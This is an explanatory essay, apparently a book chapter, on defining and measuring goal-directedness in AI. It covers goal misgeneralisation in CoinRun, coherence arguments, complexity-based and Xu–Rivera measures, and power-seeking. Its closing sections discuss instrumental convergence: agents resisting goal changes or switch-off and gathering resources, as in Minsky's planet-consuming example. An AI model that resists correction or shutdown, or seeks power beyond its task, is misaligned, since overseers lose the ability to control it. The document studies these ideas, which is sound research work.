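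*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal definition on the same idea. This definition, which we used in the tic-tac-toe example, counts something as an agent if it would change its policy if it knew that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

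Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse heads left or right across ice. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it was heading, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The example simply gives the mouse a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese, although with a real mouse it would be less clear what counts as wanting it. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

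0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. In general, heading right has an advantage of (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is 0.4 here.

If the cheese is moved so that q = 0.1, the advantage becomes −0.4, and a mouse that knows this should head left. If instead the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that p = 0.25, the mouse should again head left, because it will probably slide to the right. Changing q alters the value of each place, as devaluation does, while changing p alters the result of each action, as in the experiments with a changed lever. Either change alone reveals a mouse that heads right out of habit, because it will keep heading right.

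But if the experimenter makes both changes at once, the advantage of heading right is (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4, so right is best again and the adaptable mouse and the habitual mouse behave alike. They also behave alike after a small change, such as lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6, because heading right still has an advantage of 0.1. A test of this kind can distinguish the two mice only if the best act changes.

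For the test to apply, the mouse must also be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that lasts over many trials, to which the mouse can adapt, from one that someone makes in a single trial after the mouse has settled on a policy. A mouse that runs to the old place because it could not have known about the move has not failed the test.

This makes the verdict depend on how much learning one allows. When Balleine and colleagues gave their rats sugar water again, those that had been ill soon cut back on both actions, including the one that had not declined in the test without reward. A thermostat never learns, so if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, it will keep switching the heater at the old temperatures. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count it together with the process that created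 it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. They treat most programs trained by *reinforcement learning*, or learning from rewards by trial and error, in the same way. Training would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the policy is fixed once training ends. On this view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

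### Moving the coin

A fixed policy can still behave as if it had a goal, and that goal may differ from the one its makers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with small neural networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One network learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. A program generated the levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising a few, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

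Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its capability in a new environment but uses it for something other than what its training rewarded. If the agent had lost its capability instead, it would have died or got stuck.

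Collecting the coin doesn't prove that the agent was after it, since the coin often lies in the way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues similarly calculated how often a policy that could not see the coin would hit it anyway. Their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

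The agent behaved very consistently in training. But getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end took the same moves in every level, so a measure of how well the agent served either goal would have given the same score. Its behaviour also fitted a third goal, running toward a tall wall on the right. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which favoured "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin. The *actor*, which chooses the moves, had learned a direction, while the *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor, had learned a location. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single goal in such a system.

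In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often in the test, and a larger share helped more. In those few levels, the agent missed the reward if it ran past the coin, so the two goals no longer always earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough. An agent trained this way also found coins anywhere else in the level.

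Langosco and colleagues' other games were less encouraging. One agent learned to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese's position vary within a region around the corner, the agent still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys had been scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake rather than only as a means of opening chests.

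To say that these agents pursue the wrong goal, one first has to say that they pursue a goal. Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of the path τ that a system takes. If it is an agent, it pursues some reward R. If it is a mere device, it follows some fixed rule d. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

- p_agent(τ) = Σ η(R) · p(τ | R), summed over the possible rewards,
- p_device(τ) = Σ η(d) · p(τ | d), summed over the possible devices.

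Here η is how plausible each reward or device seemed beforehand. In one common model, p(τ | R) grows exponentially with the reward that the path earns, so one extra point makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. We can then calculate which rewards best explain the path, as Langosco and colleagues did in a small grid world. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system earns little of the intended reward in the new environment while p_agent is higher than p_device on average. Somebody still has to decide which rewards and devices to consider, and how plausible each one is.

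By this standard the CoinRun agent could have a goal, although by Kenton and colleagues' definition a fixed policy generally isn't an agent. The two standards test for different things. Moving the coin changed the layout of the level but not the controls. An agent that runs right through thousands of unfamiliar levels serves one end across many layouts, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would switch buttons if the button for "right" began to move the character left. A rat that stops pressing when the lever's effect changes shows this kind of adaptation, which the CoinRun experiment didn't test.

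### Recovering a goal by experiment

If one change of situation can rule out a candidate goal, enough well-chosen changes might rule out all but one. Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning* try to work out from a system's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined how well this works when the experimenter can choose the environments.

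They separated two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's rewards. The first is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares of a grid lead to the same behaviour everywhere as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as it makes no difference whether one counts money in dollars or cents, so no experiment can distinguish them or needs to. The second comes from observing the agent in too few situations. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, and some of these paths pass through a square y. It may care only about x, or it may also like y a little. Moving the walls can show which. If the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the experimenter learns that it values y and roughly how much.

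In the best case, the experimenter can decide what every action does in every square. Amin and Singh's procedure then has two stages.

1. Pair up the squares and let the agent choose, in each pair, between staying where it is and moving to the other square. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best square. A similar series finds the worst.
2. In every other square, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If the worst is worth 0 and the best 1, the gamble is worth 1 − α. An agent that is indifferent at α = 0.3 therefore values its square at 0.7. Adjusting α by repeated halving finds this point for all the squares at once.

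With d squares and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 squares and an error of 0.01, seven experiments find the best square, seven find the worst and seven more measure the rest, 21 in all. By contrast, in simulations on a grid of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10, the best estimate Amin and Singh obtained from a single environment was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

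The result relies on strong assumptions. The agent must behave optimally in every environment, including ones it has never met, and the experimenter must see what it would do in every square. A rat acting from habit and the CoinRun agent would both violate the first assumption. Amin and Singh also assume that rewards belong to squares. This excludes candidate goals such as "turn left every third step", and so supplies the restriction that Shah could not state in general. Finally, their method can identify an agent's goal if it has one, but cannot show that it has one. An agent that is indifferent to everything may behave in any way, so the hypothesis that it wants nothing fits every set of observations.

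### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Testers rarely have such freedom, and they often want to predict what a system will do somewhere they can't test it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, asked how far past behaviour allows this. They assumed that the system is competent and maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the training environment. At first they also assumed that the observer can see the utility, so the goal is known and only the system's model of the world is hidden.

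Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to make as many patients healthy as possible. Blood pressure also affects the disease. In the training data, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the system prescribes treatment 1. Suppose doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a good level. Bellot and colleagues built two models of the world that agree with all the training data, including the correlation between blood pressure and recovery, but make very different predictions for the new patients.

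| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | The system prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, under either model | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| New patients, under one model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| New patients, under the other model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't tell which treatment it will prescribe. Without the data, the advantage of treatment 1 under the system's model could be anything from −1 to 1. The data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8, but it still includes both positive and negative numbers, so the system could prescribe either treatment.

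In other cases the range is narrow enough to rule out a decision. This is more likely if the imposed condition, here good blood pressure, was already common in training, or if the observer has watched the system in several environments. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can never rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded.

Predicting the system's choices is harder when its goal is also hidden. The medical AI may have come to pursue its own idea of health, much as the CoinRun agent came to pursue the end of the level. If that idea matches the real measure at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy, the guaranteed limits widen a little, to −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the observations give no information about what the system will choose.

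These worst-case limits show which decisions an observer cannot rule out with certainty. Some of the models that would lead to those decisions may be far-fetched, and knowing how the environment works narrows the range further. Still, the limits qualify Shah's idea that a goal predicts what a system will do in situations nobody has observed. A goal predicts this only together with the system's beliefs about the new situation, so a system that does something surprising may have the goal everyone supposed but different beliefs than they expected.

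Bellot and colleagues cite growing evidence that large language models contain world models, in which case the same limits would apply to them. Language models' networks, like the CoinRun agent's, are usually fixed in use. But a tester can tell a language model in words that an act now has a different effect or that a reward has lost its value, much as de Wit and colleagues told people that some coins would now lose them points. The psychologists' tests are therefore easy to run on language models, though the results are harder to interpret. If a model stops collecting coins after being told that they are worthless, it may have been collecting them for their value, or it may have inferred that the user wanted it to stop.

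## A robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks option A

With the rats and the coin, an observer proposed a goal that seemed natural and then tested it. A general definition can't depend on an observer's good sense. Using utility functions seems to avoid this problem, since they can express any goal as numbers, so one might call a system goal-directed if it maximises expected utility for some utility function. Shah objected that all behaviour fits this definition, even that of a robot that only twitches.

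### Eight histories

Suppose a robot jerks left or right once a second, three times in all. There are eight possible histories, and the actual one is left, right, right (LRR). Give that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. No other history has a higher utility, so the robot has maximised its utility. If it had gone RRL, we could have given the 1 to that history instead.

This function covers only what the robot did, whereas a policy also determines what it would do after a push. Shah's construction, which Grace notes others had found before him, covers the whole policy. It gives 1 for each movement the policy prescribes given the history so far, and 0 for any other movement. For example, a policy might have the robot move left first, then in the opposite direction to its first movement, and then right if the first two movements differed or left if they were the same.

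| History | Utility if only the exact history counts | Utility if each prescribed movement counts |
|---|---|---|
| LLL | 0 | 2 |
| LLR | 0 | 1 |
| LRL | 0 | 2 |
| LRR | 1 | 3 |
| RLL | 0 | 1 |
| RLR | 0 | 2 |
| RRL | 0 | 1 |
| RRR | 0 | 0 |

Only LRR has utility 3. If someone pushes the robot so that it jerks right first, the highest utility it can still reach is 2, by going left and then right, as its policy prescribes. The robot can be in seven situations: one before the first movement, two before the second and four before the third. That makes 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the same recipe gives each one a utility function that it maximises. A robot that tosses a coin before every movement maximises a function that gives all eight histories the same utility.

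So if all we know is that the robot maximises some utility function, it could still do anything. We could write down a function that favours LRR, but only because we already knew what the robot would do. Shah wanted to use a goal to predict behaviour that nobody has observed, whereas we can infer this goal only after observing the behaviour.

This robot is different from one that *wants* to twitch, though the two are easy to confuse. A robot that tries to twitch as often as possible has a reason to protect its battery, and perhaps its off switch, so the usual argument about risk applies to it. The robot on the floor doesn't protect anything, and if its motor burns out after two movements, we can assign the value 1 to the history "left, right, then nothing".

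### Taking A whatever A is

The agent that always takes the option labelled "A" is much more orderly. If A is coffee and B is tea, it takes coffee. If someone swaps the labels, it takes tea. An observer can predict its choice even between options they have never seen, so it does better than the twitching robot on predictability, the main point in Shah's intuitions. Yet few people would say that it is pursuing a goal.

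The agent that always picks A does not act as if its goal were to take A as often as possible. If A ended all further offers and B brought a thousand more, an agent with that goal would choose B this once, but this agent would still choose A. A utility function that fits it must therefore make later choices count for much less, for instance 1 for taking A now, 1/3 for taking it next time, 1/9 for the time after that, and so on. The later terms add up to at most 1/2, so taking A now is always best. Some utility function fits every policy, including this one, but the agent behaves more like the overtrained rat at its lever than like someone who wants to take A.

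### The trader who pays to go round in a circle

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, it is odd that anyone expected to learn something about advanced AI from the idea. They expected to because of *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that a system whose preferences fit no utility function will lose things it values. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) gives the example of a trader who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple, and any fruit to nothing.

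Suppose the trader has an apple and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. It pays a cent to exchange the apple for a quince, another to exchange the quince for a pear, and a third to exchange the pear for an apple. It again has an apple, but three cents less. If fruit is for sale, it has in effect given some away for nothing. No utility function over the three fruits represents these preferences, because the apple would need a higher utility than the pear, the pear a higher utility than the quince, and the quince a higher utility than the apple.

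This argument shows that something is wrong with a set of preferences, but not with the three trades. An observer can suppose that the trader wanted to hold each fruit for a while, or likes trading. Grace compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline didn't trick the traveller, who wanted a few days in Paris. Similarly, "an apple, after a quince and a pear" is a different outcome from "an apple", and a utility function over whole histories can rank it first, just as one could rank LRR first. We could insist that only the fruit and money left at the end count, but that is an extra assumption about what the trader may want, and it would make the traveller irrational too.

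According to the coherence arguments, as AI Impacts presents them, anyone who avoids all such predictable losses must be maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem proves this. The essay describes the losses in terms of *dominated strategies*, meaning strategies for which some alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The famous theorems of decision theory show that preferences which obey certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, but not that an agent which breaks an axiom will end up with a dominated strategy.

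An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid losing through its trades even though no utility function represents those preferences. Suppose a trader prefers a fresh apple to a bruised one, but has no preference between either of them and a quince. No utility function fits, because the quince would have to be worth exactly as much as each apple, and the apples are not worth the same. The trader could lose by swapping the fresh apple for the quince and then the quince for the bruised apple. But it can easily avoid this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up.

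### Grace's reply

Grace accepted that coherence is compatible with any behaviour but argued that it can still make some behaviour more likely.

She first points out that Shah's argument is about logical implication, while risk depends on probability. Coherence might allow every behaviour and still make twitching on the floor very unlikely.

She then considers what is inside the system, naming the twitching creature Alex and supposing that it has preferences of its own. If Alex doesn't want that exact series of twitches, it is failing by its own standards, even if an observer can rationalize the twitches. If Alex notices this and is able to change, it will, and its behaviour will change too.

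Her more realistic example is an assistant program that offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to pay $7 for a better one with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't attend the classes it paid extra for. The assistant may enjoy talking to the gym's sales program. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and keep their money, and merely weighs these two aims differently from one offer to the next, it is giving away money for nothing and has a reason to stop.

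AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before such a reason leads a system to reform itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to matter. It must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, rather than conclude that losing money is good because each trade was good. A system's makers may also reform it, and competition may favour coherent systems.

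*Agency and Coherence* describes how competition could make behavior more coherent without anybody noticing an inconsistency. In its example, a population of things that copy themselves has random reflexes. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third and the third back into the first. Others never go in circles like this, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. Once these are common, they can exploit the rest, which makes incoherence an even greater disadvantage. The essay adds that machine-learning models usually train alone and so face weaker pressure to be coherent.

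Coherence can also slow an agent down. A reader of that essay compared an agent that makes no mistakes and takes one unit of time per step with a sloppier agent that takes 0.99 units and makes a mistake in 1% of its steps. The sloppy agent gets through n steps without a mistake with probability 0.99ⁿ, which stays above one half up to n = 68. Since it is also faster, it wins most races of up to 68 steps.

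Grace then guesses that a reformed creature would end up close to where it started. Suppose a creature is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. Someone could sell it a red ball for fifteen, buy it back for ten and gain five blue balls each time. Grace expects such a creature to settle on one price, say twelve. She does not expect it to start wanting an elaborate sequence of red and blue balls, or a ride on a dolphin.

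The last step is that conflicting goals waste effort. Two people who take turns driving toward different towns won't get far toward either. A company that has three chief executives in succession, each with different views, will spend much of its effort undoing its recent work. A creature that settles such conflicts puts more of its effort into one direction, and if it also stays close to where it started, it will usually look more goal-directed than before. Grace thinks such reform would rarely produce a creature that twitches for the sake of twitching.

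She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. It can't be very strong in people, who are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. For example, in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, many people make choices that fit no utility function for the prizes.

The conclusion also depends on what the agent wanted to begin with. Suppose an agent picks A nine times out of ten and gives in to an urge to pick B the tenth time. If it resolves this conflict and stays close to where it started, it will pick A every time. It is then more coherent, but it is also the kind of agent that Shah did not count as goal-directed. Grace would probably reply that real AI systems start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks. That is plausible, because people train them on such things. But in that case the goals come from training, and coherence only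 makes the system pursue them less wastefully.

A creature with odd preferences may also face no pressure to change. If it values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day, its preferences don't contradict each other. Grace notes that its owner may still want to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better. This creates pressure for the AI to agree with its owner, which makes it more goal-directed only if the owner has steady goals.

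### What counts as a preference

In the discussion under Grace's post, Shah described the argument he had meant to attack. He had often heard people reason that a superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will seize resources and kill everybody. This argument assumes only that the agent is superintelligent. Shah agreed that the argument works if one also assumes that the agent cares about something and that what it cares about is probably simple. But then one has assumed goal-directedness and is only working out its consequences.

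Shah thought the assumption was reasonable on balance, but not obvious. He could imagine superintelligent expert systems that would not be well described as caring about things, and he had similar doubts about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Another participant, Rob Bensinger, thought part of the trouble was the word "imply". Grace took it in its ordinary sense of "makes likely", while Shah meant that one thing follows logically from another.

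Ngo complained that Grace had not said what a preference inside a machine is. This complaint is harder to answer because it shows circular reasoning in her argument.

1. Any behaviour can be made to look coherent, so whether a system is really coherent depends on its preferences.
2. Something inside a system counts as a preference, Grace suggests, if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.
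3. Favouring the same outcomes across a range of circumstances is the first mark in her own gloss of goal-directedness.

We therefore have to know whether a creature is already somewhat goal-directed before we can tell whether coherence can make it goal-directed. This does little to weaken her claim that systems with weak goals tend to acquire stronger ones, which is about degree. But coherence can't replace the intuitive notion, because we need that notion to say which systems the argument applies to.

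On Grace's suggestion, the twitching robot clearly has no preference that coherence could act on, because LRR is a single history and so can't be favoured across a range of circumstances. If Alex has other preferences, which its twitching frustrates, then Alex is a different kind of creature that happens to make the same movements. The agent that always picks A is harder to classify, because in every situation it ensures that somebody takes A. If that counts as an outcome, the agent has a very steady preference for it, and anyone who denies this must say which outcomes count.

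One way out of the circle is to look at how a system stores whatever guides its choices. In a footnote, Grace mentions several possibilities, including a list of pairwise comparisons and a list that assigns an action to each situation. If the fruit trader's program contains the three comparisons, a programmer can find the cycle by reading them, without asking what the trader tends to bring about. A list of actions contains nothing that could conflict, since each situation appears once with one action beside it. The tic-tac-toe table is a list of this kind, and nothing in it would lead it to change, however badly it plays. So whether the argument applies depends on how the system stores what guides its choices, which is usually unclear for a trained neural network.

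### Which goals may count

Most attempts to save the utility-function definition restrict which functions count. Shimi favoured this approach in the same discussion. He thought people were wrong to treat every utility function as equally meaningful, and that with the right restrictions, maximising expected utility would capture most of what matters about goal-directedness. The simplest restriction would forbid goals that refer to the system's own actions. This would rule out twitching and always picking A as goals, but it would also rule out a dancer's goal of performing certain movements.

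Ngo wanted goals to be defined in terms of the system's own concepts, so that "coffee on the desk" can be a robot's goal only if the robot has something like the concept of coffee. The twitching robot need not have a concept of its whole history of twitches, so the function that favours LRR belongs to the observer, not the robot. The restriction is less effective at ruling out a goal for the agent that always picks option A, because that agent has to recognise the letter A in order to pick it. Ngo also doubted that anyone could express this definition mathematically. He pointed out that early AI researchers spent decades trying to express concepts in formal symbols and failed badly. Shimi hoped the task would be easier for someone who only wants to understand a system's behaviour than for someone who wants to build a better system.

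Others have tried to restrict goals by the length of their descriptions. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. *Goals and short descriptions* uses this measure to compare lookup tables with policies trained by reinforcement learning. A table that gives one of four actions for each of 1,000 situations needs about 2,000 bits, and almost no such table has a much shorter description. A trained policy can be described by its training algorithm and a procedure for assigning rewards, which together may take far fewer bits. Shah's construction still works, since one can always invent rewards that lead to a given table, but describing those rewards takes as many bits as describing the table.

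A limit on complexity therefore excludes most twitching robots. There are 2¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 100 jerks to the left or right, but fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits. So fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a description that short, and a utility function that favours a typical sequence has to spell it out. But the limit doesn't exclude a robot that jerks left for ever, or the agent that always takes A, whose rule is about as short as a rule can be. The limit removes contrived goals but not ones like this agent's, which are too trivial to be called goals.

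To exclude trivial goals, one has to compare the goal with the simplest description of the behaviour. Ronny Fernandez, replying to Shah, proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as a maximiser of expected utility. An efficient way to predict a chess program is to assume that it wants to win and work out which move would help. A program could predict a robot that only twitches by modelling the whole world and searching for the action that leads to the twitch, but a program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts just as well and is far shorter. Similarly, for an agent that always picks option A, a program that prints "A" is shorter than any that treats the agent as valuing the letter A. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but since each language can simulate the others, changing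 the language changes the length by at most a fixed amount.

Fernandez also offered a looser version, based on the best model available to a particular observer. Shah objected that many of his relatives understand their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want something, which is no reason to think laptops will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what an observer knows. Fernandez added that a mouse meets the definition without being dangerous, and that the danger depends on how powerfully a system optimises.

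### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who set out her programme of mathematical research on AI alignment in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), turned a similar comparison into a number. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, restate her definition. In slightly simplified notation, it is

g(π) = the largest value of K(π′) − K(u, M) over all u and M.

Here u is a candidate goal, and M is a reference computer that determines what the system expects of the world before it has seen anything. Under those expectations, π′ is the simplest policy that achieves u at least as well as the system's own policy π. The score is high if some goal has a short description but every policy that achieves it at least as well as π has a long one.

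For the robot with 100 irregular twitches, the goal "exactly these twitches" takes about 100 bits, and so does the simplest policy that achieves it, so the difference is about zero. "Any twitches at all" is a much shorter goal, but a trivial policy achieves it, so the difference is again about zero. For the agent that always takes A, the simplest policy that does as well, π′, is never longer than the agent's own policy π, whatever the goal. The score therefore can't exceed K(π). If "take A" needs ten bits, the score is at most ten. The measure excludes this agent because its rule is short, which is also why a simple limit on complexity let it through.

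Suppose that the rules of chess and the goal of winning take 1,000 bits, and that the simplest program that plays as well as some champion, choosing its moves in a reasonable time, takes 50,000. With that time limit, the champion would score at least 49,000. If only length counts, as in the formula above, a short program that tries every possible continuation plays perfect chess, though it might need longer than the age of the universe to make a move. The simplest good policy is then hardly longer than the goal plus this planner, so the champion's score can't be much higher than the length of the planner. The same is true of any finite game that a program could in principle search completely. By contrast, Xu and Rivera report an infinite score for AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer could run. To distinguish between ordinary systems, the definition needs to count running time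 as well as length.

It is also impractical because no program can calculate K in general, and finding the score would require comparing every possible goal and every possible reference computer.

### Xu and Rivera's measure

Xu and Rivera wanted something that one could calculate. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random. The other is to pick a *reward function* at random, that is, a rule that says how much each place or movement is worth, and then to find a policy that is best or nearly best for it. The goal-directedness of a policy is

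G(π) = probability of getting π by the second method ÷ probability of getting π by the first.

For example, suppose a robot can stay in its room or change to the other room at every step, and each of the two rooms is assigned a random reward for every step the robot spends there. The best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. "End up in room 1" is therefore best for half of all rewards, and "end up in room 2" for the other half. The remaining policies, always staying and always changing, are best only if the two rewards are exactly equal, which has probability 0. Choosing a policy at random gives each of the four a probability of 1/4, so the first two score 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 and the others score 0.

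An agent that always presses the button labelled "A" scores 0 if the button means "stay" and 2 if it means "room 1", because it then goes to room 1 from wherever it starts. The score sensibly reflects what the agent brings about in this building. But the agent would keep pressing the button even if someone rewired it, and the measure doesn't capture this, because it compares policies within one fixed environment.

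If rewards can also depend on movements, as Xu and Rivera allow, always staying is the best policy whenever staying brings a high reward in both rooms, so its score is no longer zero. The less we restrict the rewards, the closer we come to Shah's construction. To address this, Xu and Rivera prefer *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero except in a few places. They use sparsity as a practical substitute for simplicity and expect it to favour policies that look far ahead. But a policy's score still rises with the share of reward functions for which it is the best policy, so a system that steadily pursues one very unusual goal can score low.

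To estimate the score, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to guess how a policy had been produced. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy was made for a reward, the score is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. They generated 10,000 small worlds with ten states and four actions. The agent could always stay where it was. They calculated the best policy for half of the worlds and chose random policies for the rest. The classifiers could tell the two kinds of policy apart, and the most useful clue was that policies made for a reward stayed put less often. Those policies also passed through states from which the agent could reach more other states.

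The method worked less well in other cases. With the same clues, the classifiers could not properly distinguish policies made for sparse rewards from those made for rewards spread over the whole world. In worlds with less structure, 10,000 random rewards led to almost as many different best policies, so policies made for a reward looked much like random ones.

Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which they trained further on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, others from only one or ten chosen at random. A classifier using the models' internal activity correctly ranked the copies by how many tokens they had learned from, even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a trace in a model, but not whether the trace has anything to do with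 pursuing goals.

The most awkward result came from a simple game in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Xu and Rivera took policies that had learned the game and made the taxi move in about half of the states where it would have stayed still, chosen at random. To their surprise, their classifiers rated the altered policies as more goal-directed than the originals, and they called these tests inconclusive. The classifiers had probably learned to respond to movement, which is usual in policies made for a reward but also occurs when a taxi drives about at random.

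## An agent that gathers resources and keeps its options open

Resource gathering, the second mark in Grace's gloss, seems easier to apply than consistency, which an observer can check only against a candidate goal. Money, electricity and computing power are useful for so many purposes that an observer may see a system collecting them long before finding out what they are for. But gathering resources is evidence of a goal only if systems with goals do it more than other systems.

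### Why different goals favour the same means

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Writers on AI safety call this idea *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. One agent may want paperclips and another the digits of π, but both can use electricity, and neither can make much progress if somebody switches it off. A paperclip maker that came to dislike paperclips would make fewer of them, so it has a reason to resist having its goal changed. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recall an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture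 about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

In this reasoning, having goals leads an agent to gather resources, which is why Shah called the gathering of power a consequence of goal-directedness. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he added that an intelligent agent that never accumulates power is possible in principle, so intelligence alone doesn't lead to accumulation.

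Carlsmith points out that the argument applies to a system only if we can already say that the system wants X, knows that Y leads to X and will therefore do Y. He calls goal-directedness "clean" if a system's goals are separate from the machinery that pursues them, and "messy" if its behaviour comes from a tangle of local heuristics and impulses, as when someone walks past a jar of cookies and takes one without having decided to. People are somewhere in between, and he expects AI systems of roughly human ability to be partly messy too. Because the argument assumes that a system has goals, convergence can't establish that it does. Convergence could still make gathering resources a useful clue, but to find out how useful, we need a way to measure what the system gains.

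### Two ways to measure open options

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about the state that results:

empowerment = the largest value of I(A; S′) over all ways of choosing A,

where A is the action, S′ is the next state and I is the information that one gives about the other, in bits. In a deterministic world this is simply the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different states the agent can reach.

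A robot on a square grid can move in four directions or stay put. In the middle it can reach five squares, counting its own, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three squares and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With two moves, it can reach 13 squares from the middle of a large grid and six from the corner, or 3.70 bits against 2.58. Empowerment measures how much the robot controls where it ends up. On ice so slippery that the robot slides to a random square whatever it does, its empowerment is zero, even though it could end up in many different squares.

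Nothing in this calculation refers to a goal. Turner and colleagues instead ask how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, over many possible goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R and define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the total reward that the best policy earns starting from state s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

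Now suppose an agent stands at a fork. Left leads to one final outcome, and right leads to a free choice among three. The agent stays forever in the outcome it reaches, and each outcome has an independent random reward, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Going left yields 1/2 on average, while going right yields 3/4 because the agent can choose the best of three. These averages are the POWER values of the two positions. Their empowerment values are 0 and 1.58 bits, so the two measures agree that the right branch leaves more options open.

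They also help to predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so the best outcome is on the right with probability 3/4. This holds for any continuous distribution, as long as all the rewards are drawn from it independently.

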